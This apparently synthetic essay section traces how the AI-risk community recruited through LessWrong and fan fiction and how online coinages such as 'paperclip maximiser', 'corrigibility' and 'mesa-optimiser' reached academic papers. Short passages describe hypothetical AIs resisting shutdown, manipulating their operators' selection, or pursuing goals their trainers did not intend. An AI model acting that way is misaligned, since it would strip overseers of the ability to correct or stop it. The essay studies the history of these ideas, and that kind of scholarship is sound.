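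Yudkowsky's fiction worked far better. On 28 February 2010 he published on a fan-fiction site the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells J. K. Rowling's story with a focus on rational thinking. He used the pen name Less Wrong and released chapters until March 2015. The organiser of the 2023 LessWrong survey found the forum this way and remembered author's notes reminding readers to visit it, but on checking found that reminder in only one or two of them. By 2023 the organiser was recruiting others by coordinating meetups for readers of Scott Alexander's blog.

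The story also brought in money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, and four named the story, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. Other donors came through the argument itself. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, recorded a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of this work, who admitted he knew little about the institute's research. He valued the institute mainly for pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which he said no other group had brought to his attention.

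### What the LessWrong surveys count

LessWrong users have run surveys of their own community since 2009. All of them are voluntary, and the number of replies has ranged from 61 in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016. The table shows how people in three of these surveys said they had found the site:

| Route to LessWrong | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harry Potter story | 22.1% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
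| Already there from Overcoming Bias | 22.4% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Scott Alexander's blogs | not yet started | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Another blog | 23.5% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| People who took the survey | 1,195 | 558 | 279 |

The 2012 figures include people who skipped the question and the later ones don't, so small differences between them mean nothing. But in every column, only about one person in eight came through friends. Most came because they had read something, much of it by Yudkowsky or Alexander. Yudkowsky and Alexander could draw in people they had never met, unlike Crane's productive scientists, who recruited by supervising students and writing papers with them.

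People kept joining through the story after it ended. Among the 42 people in the 2024 survey who had joined within the past year, eight named it as what brought them and nine named Alexander's blogs. In 2012, more than half of the respondents had read every chapter published so far, but fewer than a quarter said the story had brought them to LessWrong. For the other readers, it was presumably something that members of the community read.

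Most people who arrive never write much. In the site's 2012 survey, 46 percent of respondents had never posted or commented, and only 22 percent had written a post. In 2023 the figures were about 42 and 35 percent, but that survey was half the size and may have attracted keener people, so the membership may not have become more active. Turnover was much higher among people who only read. In 2012, about a quarter of them had taken the survey a year earlier, compared with about three-quarters of those who had posted in the site's main section.

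Even fewer met in person. In 2023, 60 percent of survey respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 14 percent went regularly. More than 80 percent had never visited the community in California, where the SL4 memoirist had finally got to know people.

These surveys are biased because they miss people who read a few posts, disliked them and left. Who responds also depends on where the organisers advertise. In 2023, mentions on two podcasts brought in roughly as many responses as a banner on LessWrong's front page. The organiser of the 2012 survey knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had not heard about the survey because they used the chat channel or only went to meetups.

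### Careers, grants and university groups

People also came to AI risk through effective altruism. In a 2020 survey of the movement, personal contact was the most common answer to a multiple-choice question about how people had first heard of it. About 7 percent chose podcasts, mostly because of the writer Sam Harris, who had interviewed one of the movement's founders.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a smaller but more detailed survey that autumn. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers people who were doing, or might do, work meant to improve the long-term future, including reducing the risk from AI. The survey was by invitation only, and the staff or their advisers knew most of the 217 respondents and thought them especially promising. It asked for their life stories and their opinions of particular organisations and texts.

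The median respondent first met these ideas at age 20, in about 2015. In 36 percent of cases another person played some part, such as a friend who recommended a book. Rose classed about a quarter of cases as "personal contact", a stricter label that required that person to be central. No one person introduced more than two of the respondents, so personal recruitment was spread over many people, unlike in Crane's rural sociology. A larger share of respondents came through LessWrong and the Harry Potter story than in the general survey of effective altruists.

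The respondents also said what had most increased the good they expected to do. These are self-reports, and people may well credit a famous organisation over a conversation they have forgotten. Rose listed 34 organisations, texts and groups, and found that organisations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit, books and blog posts 20 to 30 percent, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 percent. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer all did consistently well. LessWrong as a site did less well, although many people had presumably read Yudkowsky there.

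By then newcomers no longer had to rely on someone on a mailing list noticing a good post. Student groups got 65 to 75 percent of the credit given to all local groups, and four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, accounted for 40 to 55 percent of it. In effect, the best route in was through universities, which many of the first list members had done without.

LessWrong users held a short rationality camp in the summer of 2011, which grew into the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs paid workshops. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, 6.4 percent of respondents had attended a full workshop. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the centre just over $1 million to spend over two years, and a further $304,000 for a summer programme on reasoning. By comparison, the Singularity Institute was asking SL4 subscribers for $10 a month in 2004.

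LessWrong's membership had also changed. The share of survey respondents who gave AI as their field of work or study rose from 3.3 percent in 2012 to 15.6 percent in 2023, and was 15.4 percent in 2024. Part of the increase came from the jobs and training programmes that had grown up around AI safety, and part from the growth of the AI industry as a whole, which probably brought some people to the forum who already worked in AI.

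### Who did not come

Anyone with an internet connection could read these lists and blogs, but the people who stayed were much alike. The median age in the 2023 survey was 29, and fewer than 5 percent of respondents were 50 or older. Eighty-nine percent were male at birth. Half lived in the United States, and only 11 of the 552 who named their country lived in India. Seventy-nine percent described themselves as white and not Hispanic, while four people described themselves as black. More than half worked in or studied computing.

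Eleven years earlier, 89 percent had been men, 55 percent had lived in the United States and 85 percent had been non-Hispanic white. Based on the turnover figures, the recruits had turned over several times since then, but their demographic mix had hardly changed.

Anyone could join the forum, but the routes in the table (links from similar blogs, friends and a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction) mainly reach people who resemble the existing readers. The forum is in English, and newcomers were expected to enjoy long essays about probability. Taking part also required spare time and some confidence in arguing with strangers. The Harry Potter story, which the 2023 organiser thought had reached a new audience, barely changed the balance of the sexes. In 2012, women made up about 14 percent of those it had brought in and 10 percent of respondents overall.

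The scientists Price studied were also a narrow group, but their universities had already selected them. Nobody had to turn people away from the lists and blogs, so nobody could count those who were put off. The closest thing to a measure is Open Philanthropy's survey, in which Rose found that organisations and writings associated with the rationalists got negative responses more often than others. Those responses came from people who had stayed despite their dislike, so they leave out anyone who had left.

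## How did terms coined online enter academic papers?

Several well-known terms in AI safety started on a mailing list or a blog. Philosophers and computer scientists who never joined LessWrong could still pick up its vocabulary from papers. A word is easier to trace than an idea because readers can check whether a dated text contains it.

A term can pass through four stages. Someone coins it online, a member of the network explains it in a paper, an outsider later uses it and says where it came from, and finally people use it without credit, either because they expect every reader to know it or because they don't know where it started. The time from the coinage to the first paper by a member is only a rough measure of how fast the network got its terms into print, because the earliest use anyone can find may not be the first. For instance, outsiders can't read most of the Extropians' messages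 from before July 1996.

The idea behind a term is often much older than the term. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), written while Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, traced many of the network's main arguments to works from before 1993. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give superhuman machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained that nobody should rely on switching such a machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Someone who worries about a machine resisting its off switch may therefore have got the idea from Good or from a novel, but if they call the problem "corrigibility", they probably got the word from Yudkowsky's circle.

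### Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute itself published Yudkowsky's essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized it on the mailing lists in May 2003. He objected that the institute's analysis ignored the part politics would have to play in making AI safe, and Yudkowsky replied on SL4 and on a list about artificial general intelligence.

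In a conference paper from the summer of 2003, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the top goal of a superintelligence "should be friendliness" and cited Yudkowsky, but left open what friendliness meant and how anyone would build it. His reference list dates Yudkowsky's text to 2003, but it came out in 2001.

A full explanation appeared in an academic book seven years later, when Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Some people had read the chapter by 2007. Bostrom (2009) cited "Yudkowsky 2007", probably the same chapter before publication, when he wrote that superintelligent machines might determine the future of humanity.

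Outsiders with far more readers then took up Friendly AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, which 1,200 universities have used, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* reproduces part of its discussion of risks. The textbook covers five risks, such as unemployment, in a paragraph or two each, and spends three and a half pages on the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

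Russell and Norvig credited Yudkowsky with the view that builders should design friendliness in from the start while expecting their own designs to contain mistakes. They added that a fixed set of values would be dangerous even if it worked, because an AI built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also called the task one of "mechanism design", the economists' term for writing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. A LessWrong reader who compared this with Yudkowsky's chapter wondered who had misread whom. Yudkowsky was one source among several, as the textbook pages also discuss Good, Minsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

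### Paperclips

Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains the field's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. He wrote that if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in its goal system, it might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

The earliest known use, however, is Yudkowsky's. On 11 March 2003 he mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians list, with no sign that he was introducing a new idea. Bostrom's conference ran from 28 July to 2 August in Baden-Baden. Archived copies of his home page show that he put the paper online between 29 July and 5 August, four to five months after Yudkowsky's message.

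This doesn't show who thought of the paperclip example first. Authors normally submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He cited Yudkowsky twice, for friendliness and for an experiment on whether a confined AI could persuade someone to let it out, but cited nobody for paperclips. He had used the similar example of park benches in 1998. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have claimed the money.

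An older entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom with first describing the idea, while its successor, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, credits Yudkowsky. The new title comes from a dispute over what the example means. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case where people try to give the machine a good goal, but its internal workings settle on one that looks random to them, such as making tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. His message of March 2003 fits either reading. Bostrom's meaning is the one that appeared in print and the one most people know.

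### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, since even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. *Pascal's mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), posted on Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007, gave the argument a finite form. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but someone who multiplies the number of deaths by the probability that it is true may conclude that they should pay.

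A much bigger threat can be only slightly less believable under Solomonoff induction, the mathematical rule Yudkowsky was thinking of. The rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, and very short programs can describe very large numbers. In arrow notation, 3↑3 means 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.

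If the second arrow adds ten bits to the description of the threat, the probability falls by a factor of 1,024, but the number of victims rises by a factor of about 282 billion, so the expected number of deaths rises by a factor of about 276 million. A third arrow gives a tower of powers of three more than 7 trillion levels high, and the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging* uses four arrows.

Yudkowsky expected people to laugh off the threat, but he worried that a machine following the rule strictly would not. Readers soon disputed the argument in the comments. One thought the possibilities cancelled out, because paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with numbers this large a slight difference is enough. Even someone who thinks there is only a 1 in √N chance that a threat to kill N people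 is real should expect N/√N = √N deaths, which is still enormous. A sceptic replied that anyone who reasoned this way would be at the mercy of whoever could name the largest number.

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with three acquaintances in the summer of 2006. He had found no good answer, so in the post he offered the problem to "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias". Bostrom, a philosopher whose name was on the blog, took it up. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue, appeared in the philosophy journal *Analysis* that July, 21 months after the post.

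Bostrom left out the AI, the arrows and Solomonoff induction, and turned the threat into an offer. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay up. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep his promise. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected gain in days is

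(1 / 10<sup>16</sup>) × 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 99

Pascal has already admitted that he puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, does not mind risk and does not value the future less than the present. He tries to escape the argument by doubting the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that the powers he claims are finite. Pascal can find no mistake in the argument and hands over the wallet.

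In a footnote, Bostrom credited Yudkowsky's post with the name "Pascal's Mugging", but later philosophers have often cited only Bostrom's article. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022; not the AI textbook author Stuart Russell), continues the dialogue, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Its abstract gives Bostrom as the source. By contrast, more than 100 later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to Yudkowsky's post, some from as late as 2025.

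### Decision theory on LessWrong

LessWrong's longest theoretical discussion began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You may take the closed box or both.

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both always adds $1,000 to whatever is there. Under causal decision theory, people should choose based on what their action will cause, so they should take both boxes.

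Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that would justify the choice that wins the million in Newcomb's problem. In a January 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he mentioned his "timeless decision theory" but said he was unlikely to write it up soon unless someone let him do a doctoral thesis on it. His idea was that a decision is the result of a computation, and that a good predictor has in effect run the same computation, so you should choose as if you were setting its result everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor.

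LessWrong users then looked for cases where this was not enough. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted one that he called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and paying now simply costs you $100. But before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth

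½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

That August Wei Dai, the programmer from the Extropians list, proposed that an agent should pick the best overall policy in advance and stick to it whatever it later observes. This became updateless decision theory. The forum contributed much more to it than to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had worked out mostly on his own. Some of the discussion then moved to a workshop and a separate mailing list.

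The ideas took twelve years to get from the blog post to a philosophy journal. In 2010 the Singularity Institute self-published Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a preprint that combined the earlier ideas as "functional decision theory". *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

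The title of "Cheating Death in Damascus" refers to an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will come for him there. He could pay to flee to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory he can't settle, because once he decides on one city he has reason to expect Death there and to prefer the other. Levinstein and Soares argued that since Death's prediction matches his decision either way, he should stay home and save the fare.

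Philosophers have criticised the theory, partly on blogs. Wolfgang Schwarz published his objections on his own blog in 2018, and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, posted his on LessWrong in 2019. Carl Shulman, one of Overcoming Bias's first authors, went from blog to journal instead. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, he wrote a 640-word LessWrong post in June 2013 on what to do in Newcomb's problem if you are unsure which decision theory is right. In 2021 he, MacAskill and three others published *The Evidentialist's Wager*, an article on the same kind of uncertainty, in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

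### Corrigibility and mesa-optimisers

By 2014 the network had research staff, and the terms it coined reached papers much faster. That year, by the usual account, Yudkowsky asked online what to call an AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off, and Robert Miles, a computer scientist, suggested "corrigible". In January 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, presented the paper *Corrigibility* at a workshop of a major academic AI conference.

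The paper explains why an off switch is hard to design. If an AI values finishing its task at 10 and obeying a shutdown order at 5, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If the values are reversed, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Making the two exactly equal removes both motives, but then the AI has no reason to make sure the switch works.

Outsiders credited the paper within two years. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley cited it in *The Off-Switch Game*. They argued that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan is bad. The word now also appears without credit, for example in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

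The term "mesa-optimiser" appeared online and in a paper almost simultaneously. Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked what happens if that search finds a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "inside". Its goal may differ from the one its trainers intended, much as evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. The first instalment of their paper appeared on the Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019, and the whole paper went onto the preprint server arXiv on 5 June.

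In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, many of them at Google, used the term "mesa-optimization" in the title of a paper about language models and cited Hubinger's group. They used it in a narrower and less alarming sense, to describe networks that had learned to fit a small statistical model to their input text as they processed it.

| Term | First findable use online | First paper explaining it by a member | Lag |
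|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 2001 | 2008 | 7 years |
| Paperclip maximiser | March 2003 | July or August 2003 | 4 to 5 months |
| Pascal's mugging | October 2007 | July 2009 | 21 months |
| Timeless decision theory | January 2008 | 2010, in-house (2020 in a journal, as functional decision theory) | 2 years (12 years) |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | January 2015 | About a year or less |
| Mesa-optimiser | 31 May 2019 | 5 June 2019 | 5 days |

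The lags mostly get shorter, but the places of publication also change. *Analysis* and the *Journal of Philosophy* have referees who can reject an article, while a preprint server makes only basic checks. The five-day lag is the time it took to upload a file, so it is weak evidence of how fast other academics accepted the idea.

### A term that went the other way

The term "orthogonality thesis" originated in the journal *Minds and Machines*, where *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) used it for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument was at least 13 years old by then. Bostrom had defended something close to it in a December 1998 debate with Yudkowsky, and Shulman and Joshua Fox had presented a conference paper called *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* in 2010.

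The orthogonality thesis had academic origins, but forum users turned it into shorthand and added to its content. In 2016 Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, who worked in the same department as Hanson, to say which steps of the case for AI risk he denied. The first step was orthogonality, and Yudkowsky's summary of it mentioned "compact" goals and the falsity of moral internalism, roughly the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without feeling some motive to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest "sufficiently jargony" that he couldn't tell whether he agreed.

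### Who carried the words across

In 2007 Shulman urged utilitarians to work on the danger from AI and recommended two texts by Yudkowsky. The post may have been on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where Shulman wrote, according to the EA Forum. A reader called gaverick was inclined to agree but wanted something more rigorous. Gaverick had forwarded Yudkowsky's essays and SL4 posts to other people and found that "their informality fails to impress". Shulman suggested work by Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. The exchange is easy to find today because blakestacey, a user of a forum that mocks the rationalists, quoted it for fun.

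Gaverick's complaint covered Yudkowsky's chapter for the Oxford book as well as the web essays, so publication by a university press did not make his writing look rigorous to Gaverick. Friendly readers had the same difficulty. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". According to the excerpts in the LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel*, readers who wanted such an argument basically had to construct it themselves.

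Authors who belonged to both the online and academic communities helped bring online ideas into papers by rewriting them. Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, could turn a blog post about machine reasoning into a dialogue that a philosopher could read in five minutes, and he knew which parts to leave out. Levinstein played a similar role for decision theory. David Chalmers, a much better-known philosopher, published a long paper on the singularity in 2010. A LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, told the site's readers that they could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind who took the idea seriously.

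Edited books gave the network another way into academic publishing, since an editor can invite a chapter from someone who would struggle with journal referees. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so Yudkowsky's chapter in it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought. The *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* is better evidence, since two philosophers from outside the network edited it. Its chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with problems from the near future of AI, goes on to safety and whether machines could have moral status, and leaves AIs more intelligent than people until the last section.

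In-house papers gave other writers something to cite. The current copy of *Creating Friendly AI* has an abstract, a suggested citation and the Singularity Institute's later name, so someone evidently turned the 2001 web text into a report.

Shulman's career shows how the three routes worked together. His first Overcoming Bias post, in December 2006, was 250 words long. During the foom debate in November 2008, he posted twice on brain emulation. In 2009 and 2010 he wrote or co-wrote eight papers, five for conferences and three that the Singularity Institute published itself, one of them on brain emulation. His first journal article, co-written with Bostrom and published in 2012, was more than 11,000 words long.

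### What counting can show

Six terms are too few to show how much the forums and journals borrowed from each other. The best-known attempt to survey the whole literature is *Researching Alignment Research*, which Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith and three colleagues published in June 2022. They collected alignment work from several media, including forum posts and preprints, and used software to group it by topic. They found that the field was growing quickly and several subfields were developing side by side.

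*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the five groups, which cover agents trained to act in real or simulated environments, "tools" such as language models and classifiers, theoretical foundations, the governance of AI, and how to work out what people value. Decision theory and corrigibility fit best with the foundations, so most of the terms that started online came from one part of the field.

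Papers still cite Kirchner's survey, including *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), but the survey describes the field as it was six months before ChatGPT. It also does not show who borrowed from whom, because it groups texts by topic regardless of which came first or whether either author had read the other.

Counting the academic papers that cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum would measure only part of their influence. A philosopher who cites Bostrom's *Analysis* article for Pascal's mugging adds nothing to LessWrong's total, though the problem got its name on a blog. The count would also miss anyone who cites the workshop paper on corrigibility. The better members were at turning posts into papers, the smaller the forums' share of citations would look. The count could also overstate the forums' influence on outsiders, since many of the citations come from members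 citing their friends. Separating insiders from outsiders would be hard, because anyone can read the forums under a pseudonym.

### The words that stayed behind

To judge how well the network spread terms, it is fairer to look at everything it coined than at six terms that spread. *Creating Friendly AI* alone introduced "subgoal stomp", "causal validity semantics", "shaper/anchor semantics" and "wisdom tournaments", and few people outside Yudkowsky's circle have used any of them. "Friendly AI" did spread, but most researchers now prefer "alignment". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls its subject "AI existential safety".

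Some terms fell out of use even after appearing in a paper. Bostrom wrote of a machine's "supergoal" in 2003, as Yudkowsky did, but by 2012 he was using the philosophers' term "final goals". "Mesa-optimiser" replaced "optimization daemon", an earlier name in Yudkowsky's circle for much the same thing. "Squiggle maximizer" has its own page on LessWrong but has done little to displace "paperclip maximizer".

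Ideas could also spread without the terms coined for them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Bostrom had suggested something similar in his 2003 paper, that we could ask a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. Someone who learned the idea from Bostrom's paper would have no reason to use Yudkowsky's phrase.

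Some of the terms that spread were easy for outsiders to understand without the rest of the vocabulary. "Pascal's mugging" and "paperclip maximiser" use familiar images, and "corrigible" was already in the dictionary. But "orthogonality thesis" and "mesa-optimiser" are harder to understand and also spread, so clarity to outsiders doesn't fully explain which terms spread.

Bostrom's involvement explains at least as much. He wrote the papers on paperclips and Pascal's mugging, co-edited the book with the chapter on Friendly AI, and named the orthogonality thesis. A researcher at his institute co-wrote the paper on corrigibility. Terms that interested him were much more likely to reach a journal, however useful other terms were to people on the forum.

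## How well does Crane's concept fit these networks?

Bostrom moved ideas from the lists into journals, much as the leading rural sociologists in Crane's study linked their colleagues to one another. The other parts of Crane's account fit the lists and blogs less consistently.

| Feature of an invisible college | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Informal exchange ahead of publication | Bostrom argued on the Extropians list in 1998 that a clever machine could have bad goals, and made the case in a journal in 2012. | Fits a handful of people. Most messages led to no publication. |
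| Shared research problem | SL4 existed to discuss extreme future technologies. The Extropians also argued about gun laws, and Overcoming Bias was about human error. | Fits SL4 and a circle within the Extropians. |
| A few highly active leaders | Hanson wrote 24 of the 47 posts in Overcoming Bias's first 25 days. | Fits the blog. Untested on the lists. |
| Recruitment by leaders | Most people in LessWrong's surveys came because of something they had read, often by Yudkowsky or Alexander. | Fits in part. Leaders recruited, but seldom in person. |
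| Weak ties to other fields | Hanson knew economists, Bostrom knew philosophers, and Finney knew programmers who worked on encryption. | Fits well. |
| Growth in stages | LessWrong's traffic peaked in 2011–13, fell, and recovered after 2017. | Doubtful. |

### Ties, recruits and growth

Weak ties are the part of Crane's concept that fits these networks best, partly because the internet made them so easy to form. When Wilson forwarded the Extropians' statistics to the cypherpunks in 1994, a single e-mail linked the two groups. Links like that spread news, but they rarely got an argument into a journal. Bostrom could do that because he knew both how philosophers write and what the Extropians were saying. Harvey quotes a summary of Crane's work according to which a common language helps people from different fields communicate, provided they approach research in a similar way. Probability theory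 was the common language of the economists, philosophers and programmers on Overcoming Bias.

The leaders of these networks could not choose whom they recruited. A professor picks a student, watches them work and can help them find an academic job, but Yudkowsky learned that someone had read the Sequences only if that person commented, gave money or turned up in Berkeley.

Growth is the hardest feature to judge. *Building the field of AI safety* counts a few dozen people working full-time to reduce the risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, an increase of 3,000 percent. Exponential growth would mean that the number doubled about every 19 months and rose by about 350 in the last year, while linear growth would mean that it rose by about 120 every year. Two counts are consistent with exponential, linear or S-shaped growth, so Hagstrom's objection to Crane's graphs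 applies even more strongly here.

The article attributes some of the increase to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruitment and training. Crane's curve leaves out both, because it assumes that newcomers arrive only through contact with people already inside. Her equation needs another term:

dN/dt = (m + rN)(1 − N/K)

Here m is the number of people who would join each year because of news stories, films or paid training places, even if no member ever spoke to them. Frank Bass used an equation of this kind in 1969 to forecast sales of new household goods. When m is large, a field can grow quickly without any invisible college, so the boom after 2017 is poor evidence that one existed.

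The timing also fits poorly, because Crane expected informal contact to increase just as growth took off. The Extropians were already arguing every day around 2000, but the field still had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer found that much of an area's innovation comes early. That does fit this long, slow start, since most of the well-known terms that began on the lists and forums date from before 2017. But older terms have had longer to become well known, which may partly explain the match.

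### The people a bibliography would miss

Crane found her scientists by listing everyone who had published in an area. Anyone who tried this for AI risk in 2003 would have found Good, Vinge, Bostrom and a few others, and would have missed nearly everyone on SL4. Even the "transients" in Crane's study had published at least one paper, so by that standard most members of the lists never entered the field.

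Crane let her respondents name outsiders, but mailing-list archives hold only what subscribers wrote to each other. They leave out people such as a subscriber's doctoral supervisor or friends at work. A map of replies would therefore make the Extropians look more self-contained than they were.

The lists also did a different job from Price's colleges, which cut down their members' reading "by reducing a large group to a small select one", as quoted by Harvey. The Extropians list gave its subscribers more to read. The network had no good way to cut down its members' reading until LessWrong began to rank posts by votes.

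The scientists Price studied could be informal because a journal article usually followed, with the mistakes removed and the argument in order. The lists usually produced no such article, so a newcomer who wanted to know why AI might be dangerous had to read the original debates, including arguments that participants later abandoned. The Sequences and the book of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate eventually organized the arguments, as journal articles would have, but nobody outside the network had refereed them.

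Crane's concept does not always suit professional researchers either. One study in education tested it on 62 prolific scholars, chosen by counting their articles in two journals, using citations and the scholars' own reports of whom they dealt with. It found no robust support for an invisible college among them. A poor fit among amateurs is therefore less surprising, and may not be due only to their lack of academic training.

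### Was the core the college?

Price's invisible colleges had about a hundred members at most, and the archive of the old Extropians list has about 2,000 authors. The whole list was too big to be an invisible college, but a smaller group on it may have been one.

Price's rule that the square root of the number of authors produces half the work roughly predicts that 45 of the 2,000 authors wrote half of the 130,000 messages. Those 45 would have averaged about 1,440 messages each over eight years, or one every two days, and everybody else about 33. A core of 45 would be well within Price's limit.

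The announcement of the searchable archive gives totals and no ranking of posters, but anyone with some programming skill could work out the ranking. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* links to the raw messages and has a page for each author. The test would go roughly like this:

1. Combine the addresses that belong to the same person, because people changed jobs and internet providers. The true number of authors is probably below 2,000.
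2. Sort the messages by the archive's monthly folders, not by the date on each message. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 claims to run from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong.
3. Remove the text that each message quotes from earlier ones, then rank the authors for each year and work out the share of messages from the top 10, 45 and 100.
4. Repeat the count for threads about AI. The busiest people on the list as a whole may have been arguing about gun laws.

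A high share for the top 45 would not settle whether Crane's concept fits, because online groups are often this uneven. Suppose the second most active person writes half as much as the first, the third writes a third as much, and so on. The top 45 of 2,000 people would then write 54 percent of all messages, whether the group discussed research or football.

Crane's method gives a better test, because she also asked whether the productive few held the others together. A researcher could link any two people who had replied to each other, delete the top 45, and see whether the rest still formed one network. If deleting them broke the network into fragments and deleting 45 people at random did not, the core held the network together as Crane's high producers did. The test would still miss influence on silent readers, since every subscriber received every message and could learn from Hanson for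 years without replying to him.

It would also help to know whether the core members stayed together. One veteran of the Extropians suspects that the most common names on the old list mostly appear on its successor too. If so, the regulars moved as a group, which a loose crowd of hobbyists would be less likely to do.

There may have been no core in quiet periods. Wilson reported a slow week with 24 messages. By Price's rule, the busiest four or five people should have written 12 of them, but the busiest five wrote only eight.

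Overcoming Bias had a much clearer core in Hanson and Yudkowsky. LessWrong also had a large audience of people who never wrote anything. Crane did not need a category for such people, because few outsiders read about the theory of finite groups. LessWrong's audience mattered because its members voted, donated and told friends about the site, and some came back years later to do research.

The core members' conversations that most resembled an invisible college took place at workshops and in person in California, and may not be in the public archives. The nearest equivalent of Price's hundred scientists is probably a private circle behind the public forum. Nobody can measure that circle from the forum's posts.

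### Mullins and the move indoors

In *Theories and Theory Groups in Contemporary American Sociology* (1973), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins proposed a theory of how intellectual groups form that differs from Crane's. Crane remembered him as one of the researchers at Price's conference at Yale.

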